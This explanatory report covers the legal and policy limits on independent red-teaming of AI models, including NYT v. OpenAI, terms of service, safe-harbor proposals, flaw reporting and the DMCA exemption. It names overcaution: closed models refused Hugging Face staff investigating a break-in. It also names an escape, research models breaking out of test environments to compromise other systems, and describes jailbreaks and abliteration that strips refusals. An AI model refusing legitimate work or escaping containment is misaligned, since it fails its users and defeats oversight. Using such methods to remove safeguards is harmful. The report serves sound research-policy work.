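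The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) calls OpenAI's hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It says the Times prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of Times articles, and needed to do so only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

The two descriptions of the method differ more in tone than in substance, since typing an article's opening sentences gives the model a portion of it. The disagreement is over whether that counts as an attack, and "hack" was a loose word for it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

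OpenAI's contract argument was better, though still not very good. It cited terms from March 2023 that barred customers from using the service to infringe other people's rights or to "extract data". The infringement rule fits badly because the New York Times can't infringe its own copyright. The data extraction rule fits better, but if it covers every attempt to find out what a model has memorized, it forbids one of the few ways outsiders can study training data that a company keeps secret.

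OpenAI's strongest argument was that ChatGPT rarely reproduced the articles. If a determined tester needed tens of thousands of attempts to get 100 examples, few readers are likely to use ChatGPT to avoid paying for a subscription. This is relevant to how much business the newspaper lost, but it does not rebut the charge that the model had memorized the articles.

OpenAI sought to dismiss only some of the Times's claims, for reasons such as time limits and the reach of copyright law. It accused the Times of hacking to discredit the newspaper's examples. Longpre and colleagues therefore overstated what happened when they wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI had tried to have the lawsuit dismissed on the ground that the Times's research was hacking.

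Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion on April 4, 2025, and allowed the newspaper to pursue its claim of contributory infringement, which alleges that the defendants contributed to infringement by the models' users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him citing the "more than 100 pages of examples" in Exhibit J. According to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025), such examples, together with "widely publicized" infringement by users, were enough for the claim to go ahead.

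At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true, so Stein was not endorsing the way the Times had tested. McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling* describes narrow holdings on copyright, trademark and time limits, but none on the hacking accusation.

The contributory claim has since become less secure. The Supreme Court changed the standard for such claims in a 2026 case between Cox Communications and Sony, and OpenAI asked for judgment on that basis. In its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times sought to revise its complaint. Lidgett (2026) reported in *NYT, Daily News Blocked From Recasting Some AI Claims* that a judge refused in August to let the newspaper amend its contributory claims against Microsoft.

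OpenAI also kept trying to find out how the newspaper had made Exhibit J. In March 2026 it asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was fair, because successes alone don't show how common a fault is. A hundred successes would suggest a common fault if they took 200 attempts, but a rare one if they took 50,000.

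### Who can measure how often a model fails

The lawsuit also gave the newspaper evidence that an ordinary tester could not have obtained. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI had wanted to search itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that another order in March covered 88 million output logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles.

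According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court on October 23, 2026, that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in every 830,000. OpenAI said the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. The number comes from one side of a lawsuit and covers only word-for-word copying, and logs from before the filter may give a different result. It is still much better evidence than Exhibit J of what happens to ordinary users.

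A university researcher with the same question has no lawsuit in which to demand the logs. She can show that a failure is possible, and with enough queries she can estimate how often her own prompts cause it. But she would need the provider's logs to find out how often it happens to other users.

On November 2, 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their motion for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The motion concerns only how OpenAI trained its models, so the court could decide it without ruling on whether the Times tested the models fairly.

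### What the terms forbade in 2023 and early 2024

Longpre and colleagues found that by March 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work that had exposed flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. The terms prohibited outputs such as hate speech, misinformation and abusive images. Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly disallowed "adversarial testing", which left little room to argue that the ban did not cover careful tests.

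OpenAI's rule against extracting data can also affect testers who send only harmless prompts. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one reply is weak evidence of how reliable a safeguard is. A tester may need thousands of replies, and collecting them with a program could look like data extraction.

Researchers also want to see how a model arrives at its answers, which may require, for example, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or the version from before safety training. Longpre and colleagues write that companies rarely provide this access for their proprietary models. Without it, researchers have to infer the cause of a failure from the model's replies, which takes more queries.

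Some companies also tried to limit how people could use what they found. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's license for Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation. Like Midjourney's threat to recover its losses, this clause does little to prevent dangerous outputs, but makes collecting evidence that an artist or publisher could use in court riskier.

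The exceptions for research were vague. Companies often said in their documentation that they supported independent research, but did not say when red teaming would comply with their usage policies. OpenAI had recently begun to protect some academic work on model safety, though it was unclear how much. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at Google, Anthropic or Meta. Google did give users some explanation of its enforcement.

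A company can rewrite such terms at any time, as Midjourney did during Southen's tests and Voatz did after a student's. A tester should therefore save a dated copy of the terms before starting, because it may be her best evidence of what the company permitted at the time if a dispute arises.

### Vetted access to advanced cyber capabilities

Some capabilities are too risky to give to every customer but too useful to withhold entirely. In a vetted-access program, a provider checks who a customer is and what the work is for, then unlocks functions that the model refuses to perform for ordinary accounts. Advanced hacking is an obvious candidate because defenders and intruders make much the same requests.

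A stated purpose in the prompt cannot replace that check, because a terrorist could also claim to be a researcher. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, asked AI models for help with attacks. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, an open-weight model helped at least seven times as often when the testers claimed to be researchers as when they claimed to be terrorists.

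Strict refusals also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff asked advanced closed models to help them investigate. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the models misclassified this as an attack and refused, so the staff used Chinese open-weight models instead. A lone researcher with an ordinary account can expect similar trouble if a well-known company couldn't get help investigating a break-in on its own servers.

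A tester outside a vetted program can check whether the public version of a model refuses a hacking request. If it does, she can't tell how well it would have done the task for an approved customer, because the model may be incapable of the attack or fully capable but blocked by a filter that someone will eventually bypass. She therefore has no good way to check a provider's claims that a capability is dangerous enough to restrict and that the public version is safe. She also can't test whether the vetting keeps impostors out without lying on an application.

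Approved testers can answer some of these questions, but the provider usually chooses them. Longpre and colleagues found that the research access programs of early 2024, which were not specifically for cyber work, often did not tell applicants they had been rejected. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. A company has to choose testers carefully when the capability is dangerous, but it could also favor people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

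Outsiders may not learn much from government testing either. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. There are good reasons to keep details of a model's hacking skills secret, but independent researchers then have to trust results they can't check.

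### How often companies act against testers

The best argument against worrying too much about terms of service is that so much research breaks them. Outsiders have published many jailbreaks, automated attack generators, and methods for removing a model's safeguards through the provider's own retraining service. Longpre and colleagues, who want stronger protection for this work, acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement is "often lax".

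The terrorism tests look like an even stronger example. Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, some beginning "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm." A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if its refusal score, which gave more weight to more serious subjects, was below 90 out of 100. Three in five models failed. The group measured whether a model provided what the tester asked for, not whether anyone could have used it to carry out an attack.

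On October 8, 2026, the group sent its findings to the companies it named and invited comment. Meta defended its safety evaluations in a response to CBS News. Jernite welcomed the benchmark but objected to some of the group's recommendations. Neither reply, as CBS News reported it, included a threat against the testers.

How much this proves depends on what access the group had. CBS News does not report whether the group asked permission or how it reached the closed models. If it used ordinary accounts, the companies tolerated a very clear breach of their usage policies. If the companies had agreed beforehand, the example shows only that they will work with an established organization backed by several governments. The companies had also had little time to respond by the end of October.

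It is hard to say how often companies suspend researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at four companies, with more at Midjourney than at any other, but they gave no totals. Counting all closed accounts would not answer the question, because providers may not know which accounts belonged to researchers.

Published research is also a biased sample, since it leaves out studies that people abandoned or never began. Longpre and colleagues admit their own evidence has the same flaw, because it came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research. Even these people described researchers who waited to see what others got away with, tested mild prompts instead of dangerous ones, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Some of that is ordinary caution about harmful material, which would exist without any terms of service.

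The threat of a lawsuit may influence enforcement as much as the danger of the output does. Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen, whose pictures were harmless to look at but useful to any studio that wanted to sue. OpenAI accused the Times of hacking in a filing that responded to a demand for billions of dollars. Two cases can't establish a pattern, especially as most of the other suspended researchers have remained anonymous. But they suggest that lax enforcement against jailbreaks doesn't reliably predict how a company will treat research that could cost it money.

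### Testing models that anyone can download

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can test it on her own computer, where the developer doesn't see her prompts and can't cut off her access. Longpre and colleagues say this is why so much red teaming in early 2024 used Meta's Llama models. A license may still restrict what the researcher does.

She can also alter the model to run an experiment that ordinary customers can't run on a hosted one. The experiment uses abliteration, which means finding the patterns in the weights that a model uses to recognize harmful requests and canceling them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, scored 97 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. Comparing the two versions shows how the original would have answered if it had not refused, so she can examine the model's knowledge and its safeguards separately.

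Results from tests on a downloaded model don't always apply to commercial products. A hosted service may add filters that the downloaded model lacks, and its model may be far more capable. Researchers generally prefer to test systems that millions of people already use, because a flaw in one is an immediate risk. Many of those systems are available only through an account.

Attackers benefit from the same freedom. In the autumn of 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to Tech Against Terrorism. The group found that abliterated versions of popular models appeared online within three days of release. On a laptop, it ran a build advertised as an Alibaba model with its safeguards removed, and the model answered requests about making a biological toxin and explosives.

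Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make their models harder to abliterate, or strip of refusals, and public repositories to ban stripped versions. Jernite replied that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research, and that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful, as Hugging Face found when it needed help with a break-in at the company. A hosting ban would probably do little to stop skilled attackers, who can abliterate a small model in minutes with free tools. It would do more to stop casual users, including would-be terrorists with no technical ability and researchers who rely on stripped models made by others.

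## The 2024 proposal for legal and technical safe harbors

On March 5, 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises to outsiders who test their systems. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed its published rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts.

A company could offer the legal safe harbor by revising its published terms. The technical safe harbor is much harder to provide, because someone has to determine whether an account that repeatedly requests prohibited material belongs to a researcher. The proposal relies on universities and nonprofits to help with this, so it helps testers who work alone the least.

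### The paper and the open letter

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* has 23 authors, most of them at American universities. One is Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned. Longpre and colleagues write that the proposals came from their own experience testing AI models, so they know the problem well but also stand to benefit if the proposals are adopted.

They released an open letter on the same day. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two demands. The first was a legal safe harbor for research on "safety, security, and trustworthiness" that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. The second was "more equitable access", meaning that independent reviewers would assess researchers' applications. This would protect researchers who follow the rules from suspension and stop companies from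 choosing their own evaluators.

Lucas Mearian reported that the letter, sent to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had more than 150 signatories. The count soon passed 300, including artists, journalists and lawyers, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. It eventually passed 350, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The signatories called their requests "simple policy changes", which fairly describes the legal promise but not the technical one.

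### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven AI companies. All seven had a usage policy, but none offered a full legal safe harbor for research beyond computer security.

| Company | Protection for outside testers | Details how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it blocks a request | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
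| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, without a legal promise | No | No | No |

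The survey's entry for Google is doubtful. The notes list Google among the companies with no safe harbor, but the paper's main text and Longpre and colleagues' announcement of the letter say it offers some legal protection for security research.

Protection depended largely on whether the work counted as security or safety research. A tester who found a way into other customers' accounts could claim protection at three of these companies, but one who got a chatbot to produce hate speech usually could not, even though that test was less intrusive. Cohere came closest to permitting safety research, allowing "intentional stress testing" of its models if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

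OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor in late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal. This is the paper's best evidence that a company might agree if researchers asked. But the survey covers only what companies published, and a written policy can differ from practice, as when Midjourney kept banning Southen even though it had an appeals process.

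### Evidence that the rules deterred research

The paper's account of how these policies affected research is based on the informal discussions mentioned earlier, among the authors and colleagues who also test AI models. Longpre and colleagues call this sample "imperfect" and don't say how many people they spoke to or how many described each problem. The discussions can therefore show how the rules might distort research, but not how often they do.

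Researchers had reason to wait and see what happened to others, and to study text rather than images, which are more provocative, or models that operate other software. They also disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and whether to publish the prompts that worked or only the finding. Companies differed just as widely in how they handled reports and whether they answered them. Without agreed norms, even careful researchers can't be sure that a company will consider their conduct responsible.

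The paper gives no example of an AI company suing a researcher over a test. The closest case it cites is one in which The New York Times sued OpenAI, and OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its products. The paper cites a stronger precedent from social media, a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit. For AI testers in 2024, account suspension was a more immediate risk than a lawsuit.

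### How the legal safe harbor would work

Longpre and colleagues drafted a commitment for companies to publish. A company that published it would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for testing. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and make no claim under copyright law for getting around technical locks. It would also waive any of its terms that forbid the research. For someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account, the waiver is probably the most useful part, because after *Van Buren* a contract claim is harder to rule out than a CFAA claim.

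The research could cover any behavior of the AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids. In return, the researcher would have to:

- test only the systems that the company lists
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop if she came across other people's data, report it at once and delete her copies
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days

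Researchers would not have to apply for the protection. It would depend on their conduct, which they would have to justify in court if a dispute reached one. The authors also give this as their answer to the worry that criminals would pose as researchers. A company could still sue a fraudster who called himself a researcher but jailbroke a model to write scam emails and then sent them, because he would have harmed people and reported nothing.

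That answer works well for lawsuits, because a contract claim is unlikely to deter somebody planning a serious crime, so a company gives up little protection by promising not to bring one against researchers. Judging good faith afterwards is harder on honest testers, who can't be certain in advance that they qualify and may not be able to afford a court case to find out. The 2025 follow-up proposal would reduce this problem by having a company refrain from legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules.

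In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A company has an interest in finding bad faith when research embarrasses it, and researchers can't rely much on a promise that the company can cancel on its own judgment. Under the proposal, the company could still argue that a tester had acted in bad faith, but someone other than the company would decide.

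A company's promise not to sue can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, because the company can waive only its own claims. It might still help a defendant in a CFAA case, since the company would have authorized the testing beforehand. It wouldn't help where the output itself is illegal, as certain images are in some places. Under the proposal, governments would deal with those cases by passing a law or adopting a policy like the Justice Department's of 2022.

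Under the draft commitment, the company would not pay a researcher's legal costs, although the open letter asked for a safe harbor that would "indemnify" research, which usually means covering someone's losses. If a film studio sued a tester over pictures she had generated, the AI company would take steps to make it known that she had acted in good faith, but she would have to pay for her own lawyer.

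### The 2022 proposal for social media research

The legal safe harbor resembles one that Alex Abdo and four colleagues proposed for social media in a January 2022 Knight Institute paper. They wanted to protect journalists and researchers who collect public posts automatically, gather data that users volunteer, or set up accounts to see what a platform shows different kinds of people. A project would qualify if it aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protected users' privacy and did not materially burden the platform.

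Abdo and his colleagues wanted Congress to write the safe harbor into law, which would bind companies that refused to cooperate. Their draft bill rules out both civil and criminal liability. Courts would decide whether a project qualifies, and anyone could rely on the safe harbor, with or without a university post or a press card. One of their reasons for this design was that letting companies or officials define "journalist" or "researcher" would undermine the protection. Three senators copied the text almost word for word into a draft bill on platform transparency, and a later bill in Congress also had a section on such a safe harbor.

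In 2018, the institute had first asked Facebook to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms. Facebook considered the idea for months and refused, saying that it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones. Abdo and his colleagues answer that the law already makes such distinctions. US health-privacy law, for instance, permits some research on medical records without the patients' consent. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because health researchers normally need a review board's approval before using records without consent, which is closer to vetting people in advance than to judging their good faith later.

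Facebook's refusal also suggests a weakness in the 2024 proposal, which depends on companies agreeing to it. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, few had kept that promise. Starting with voluntary promises can still be useful. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues write in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that voluntary programs can give organizations practice in turning reports of harm into repairs, and so lead to deeper change. A company can also publish a promise long before a legislature passes a bill, though it can withdraw the promise just as quickly.

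The two proposals differ most over access. In the fall of 2020, Facebook told two New York University researchers to stop using Ad Observer, a browser plug-in through which volunteers shared the advertisements they saw. The researchers declined, and Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from its advertising archive. The Knight Institute's bill would have protected them from a lawsuit but would not have reopened their accounts, because it leaves platforms free to put up technical barriers. Social media researchers can sometimes work around such barriers with help from volunteers, but someone testing a hosted AI model usually can't send a prompt without an account. Longpre and colleagues added a technical safe harbor for this reason.

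### How the technical safe harbor would work

The draft commitment is more cautious here. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to meet this commitment.

The company could let universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. These institutions would give approved researchers API keys, the codes that identify whose software is sending prompts to a model. The company could trace any misuse to the institution that issued the key, and that institution would be responsible. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for researchers who wanted its social media data.

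A company that didn't want to share this decision could offer a fair appeal instead. It would publish its criteria, give reasons for a suspension and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized, ideally after an independent review.

Impostors are a more serious problem under the technical safe harbor than under the legal one, because suspending an account can stop someone from getting dangerous material, while an investigation afterwards may come too late. The authors acknowledge that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty, and they rely on sponsors and traceable keys to solve it. The proposal doesn't ask companies to switch off a model's own refusals, so impostors would still have to get past those. But a protected account would give impostors more attempts, and they might steal a researcher's key instead of applying for one.

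Vetting would also cost money. The paper suggests that companies were already slow to answer applications because they had assigned few people to the task. Passing the work to universities would shift the cost to them, since each would need someone to read applications and respond to complaints. The authors expect institutions to accept this in exchange for wider participation in testing. That seems plausible for a large university with a research office, but less so for a small nonprofit. Because institutions would answer for misuse, their lawyers might also turn down the riskiest projects, including some of the most valuable ones.

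Those institutions could also become gatekeepers. Longpre and colleagues admit that their plan would have "severe limitations" if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. They therefore want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, to help choose the partners. NAIRR would be more neutral than a company, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers because they donate some of the computing credits it hands out.

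A larger network of partners still wouldn't help someone who has no institution. The paper's detailed version of the plan includes a check on whether an account belongs to somebody at a recognized academic or research organization. Southen, a freelance artist when Midjourney banned him, would probably have failed that check unless an organization had agreed to sponsor him. His suspension is the only one the paper describes. The authors wanted to protect people like him, and their legal safe harbor would do so, but their technical one might not.

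### One suspension, with and without the protections

Suppose that Joan Petrie, an invented doctoral student in public health, suspects that a popular chatbot will write false vaccine notices in Somali, although it refuses to write them in English. She writes 100 requests in each language. Because the chatbot's answers vary, she plans to send each request 20 times, or 4,000 prompts in all, from her laboratory's shared account.

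The company offers neither safe harbor. On the sixth day its software detects the forbidden requests, closes the account and sends a form email. Petrie has 1,500 replies, nearly all to the English requests. A colleague's unrelated project stops too, because it used the same login. The company has no appeals process. Petrie could open another account under a different email address, but after a ban that might expose her to a claim under the CFAA. She repeats the study on a small model that she can download. The paper she publishes has no findings about the chatbot that Somali speakers use, and the company never learns of the flaw.

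Suppose the company offers both protections. Before she begins, Petrie registers her name, university, supervisor and API key, along with the dates of the study and the forbidden content she expects to produce. The software flags her on the sixth day, as before, but this time an employee finds her registration. The employee checks that she works at a recognized institution, that her prompts match the plan, and that she hasn't published a flaw without giving notice, then leaves the account open. If the company still had doubts, it could suspend her, but it would have to give her supervisor a reason, and she could appeal to an independent reviewer. Petrie finishes the study, reports the flaw and publishes 90 days later. The company can't sue her for breaking the usage policy, because it has waived that rule for her research.

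One smaller problem is that the paper suggests 30 days as a fair time for an appeal but doesn't say that the account would stay open meanwhile, so the company might replace the model before a suspended researcher regained access. Another is that registration suits planned experiments better than open-ended exploration. If the chatbot unexpectedly produced a false election notice and the researcher investigated it, her prompts would no longer match her registration form. A quick way to amend the form would solve this if the company responded promptly.

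An open account also wouldn't remove the limits described earlier on studying hosted models, which Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) documents too. Petrie still couldn't tell whether the chatbot's filter or the model itself was at fault, or how many Somali speakers had received false advice. Longpre and colleagues see the technical safe harbor as a precondition for deeper access, not a replacement for it.

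### The 2025 follow-up on reporting flaws

Both safe harbors require researchers to report what they find, which assumes that someone is ready to receive the report. A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, addressed this problem in March 2025, with 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft. As Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the paper argues that many researchers never report the flaws they discover, or tell only one company when the same flaw affects several. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre as calling the situation "a little bit of the Wild West".

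The authors designed a standard report for AI flaws. It names the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and identifies the policy it violates. If the flaw is a bad output, the researcher should also state how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. The New York Times's Exhibit J lacked that figure.

Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept anonymous reports and to pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would forward each report to every affected company and, after a delay, inform the public. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, taking in reports and helping vendors agree on when to publish. According to Farid Johnson, in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, Longpre and Appel also urged governments in 2025 to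 give priority, when buying AI systems, to those that outsiders had evaluated.

The center is partly an answer to the objection that publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. The 2024 proposal addressed this with a confidentiality period, usually 90 days, a familiar compromise for ordinary software that works less well for AI models. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, so publishing it after 90 days could endanger a company that had no warning. The center could alert all the companies at once and set a longer delay for sensitive flaws.

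Companies and researchers also disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote Google as saying that the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right about even some flaws, 90 days will sometimes be too short. In those cases, a researcher could publish that a safeguard fails, and how often, but withhold the prompts that defeat it.

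The objection also leaves out what people do when they have no good way to report a flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that many jailbreaks end up on social media, where attackers can read them before any company has time to respond. A safe harbor that requires a period of silence would probably keep some of those jailbreaks private for longer, but it can't do much about people who post them for fun or attention.

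### Reporting in practice by mid-2026

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free tool built on the 2025 proposal. They had compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that these required different information, classified harms differently and had different rules about sharing reports. Someone who wanted to notify a dozen organizations might need a day or more to fill in the forms. FLARE-AI has six required questions, plus optional ones where they apply, and produces one report for all the recipients. At its release, it delivered reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to accept them, so researchers had to send the rest themselves.

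Even a well-designed reporting form can't make a company respond. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of dangerous request. He attached redacted screenshots of some of the worst answers and received only an automated reply. This is one case, and the account is his own, but it shows how little a duty to report achieves when the company has no duty to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because a record of the warning could help someone sue them. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and an understaffed safety team could explain the silence just as well.

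Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to non-disclosure agreements. They found that the bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons required participants to keep their findings secret indefinitely unless the company agreed to release them, whereas the 2024 proposal asks researchers to keep a flaw secret for a limited time. A researcher who signs gets permission to test and may earn money, but she can't warn the public, and it is unclear whether she may tell another company that its model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and dangerous answers should stay secret, but they want researchers to be free to describe the flaw in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay, and to notify governments and other affected companies sooner.

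They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade their severity and coordinate repairs. Companies would no longer do the grading, since they have a reason to play down their own failures. The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submitted a report, so it too could shut people out, but a rejected researcher would lose a place to report, not the account she needs for testing.

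All these plans concern AI systems that outsiders can already reach, and the 2024 paper covers only publicly released ones. Some of the most serious tests, however, take place before release. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz points out that the results of those tests remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that run them. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their testing environments and compromised other organizations' systems, Holz writes, outsiders could not reproduce or verify what had happened. A promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers would not have given them access to those models.

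## The refused copyright exemption for AI research

While Longpre and colleagues were asking AI companies for voluntary promises, some of them also asked the US government to exempt people who study untrustworthy behavior in AI systems from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This protection would not have needed any company's consent. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office's reasons were more helpful to testers than the result, because it concluded that most of the testing described to it probably did not violate section 1201.

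### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed the Act in 1998, when it feared that digital technology would let people make perfect copies of films, music and software on a vast scale. Section 1201 legally protects the technical locks that copyright owners use to prevent such copying. Nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so the ban applies to locks on the code in phones, cars and medical devices.

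Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person must supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A password is a simple example. The statute also defines circumventing the measure, which means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the owner's authority.

Some people have lawful reasons to get past a lock, so Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into the law, including ones for encryption research and security testing. It also created a procedure for temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who directs the Copyright Office, recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who can adopt them for the next three years. The first round produced two exemptions in 2000, and the 2024 round produced more than two dozen.

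The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's formal recommendation, sets out what the evidence must show. At least some of the works involved must be under copyright, and the planned use must be likely lawful. Section 1201 itself must be the obstacle to that use, and it must be causing users real harm or be more likely than not to do so within three years.

Even a successful petitioner gets limited protection. A temporary exemption lets people bypass a lock but does not let them distribute tools designed to bypass it. The Librarian also cannot release anyone from a contract or from another law, such as the CFAA.

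### The existing exemption for security research

One of the temporary exemptions covers people who bypass locks on software for good-faith security research. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have authorization from the computer's owner or operator. An app on the tester's own phone fits the first option. The second helps when the operator and the copyright owner are different parties. For example, a hospital might let a tester attack software it licenses from a supplier that would prefer no testing.

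This is little help to someone testing a hosted chatbot. The model runs on the company's computers, so the tester needs authorization from the operator, which usually also owns the software. She therefore qualifies for an exemption only if the company gives permission, and with that permission she doesn't need one.

The exemption is also limited to work on security flaws, as is the Justice Department's charging policy. Supporters of the AI petition doubted that work on racial bias would qualify.

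### How a petition about bias grew

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition in 2023, asking for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no wording for the exemption and did not speak at the public hearing. Other people soon took over arguing for it.

The bounty platform HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, wanted the exemption to also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copied works. The two policy groups also wanted it to cover AI systems that do not generate text or pictures. Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and other academics took part as the Joint Academic Researchers. They replaced the council's term "alignment research" with "trustworthiness research", which they considered broader and more familiar. In August 2024, the council and the Joint Academic Researchers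 were still asking for an exemption "not limited to security or safety" (*Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024).

The practical argument for this breadth was that a researcher may use the same jailbreak to ask for hate speech, malware and medical advice, and it would be odd if the legality of the test depended on which she asked for. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted this point after looking at a study that used much the same method to test jailbreaks in 13 forbidden scenarios.

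The petition had support inside the government. John Lynch, the Justice Department official who had testified in *Sandvig* about the chance of a prosecution, wrote to the Copyright Office on April 15, 2024, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. The U.S. Copyright Office summarizes both letters as stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. Cohen, in *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, quotes Warner as calling research into bias and other harmful outputs "essential to ensuring public safety and equity". Perlmutter already agreed that the research was valuable, but the petition was weak because it lacked evidence that section 1201 was preventing that research.

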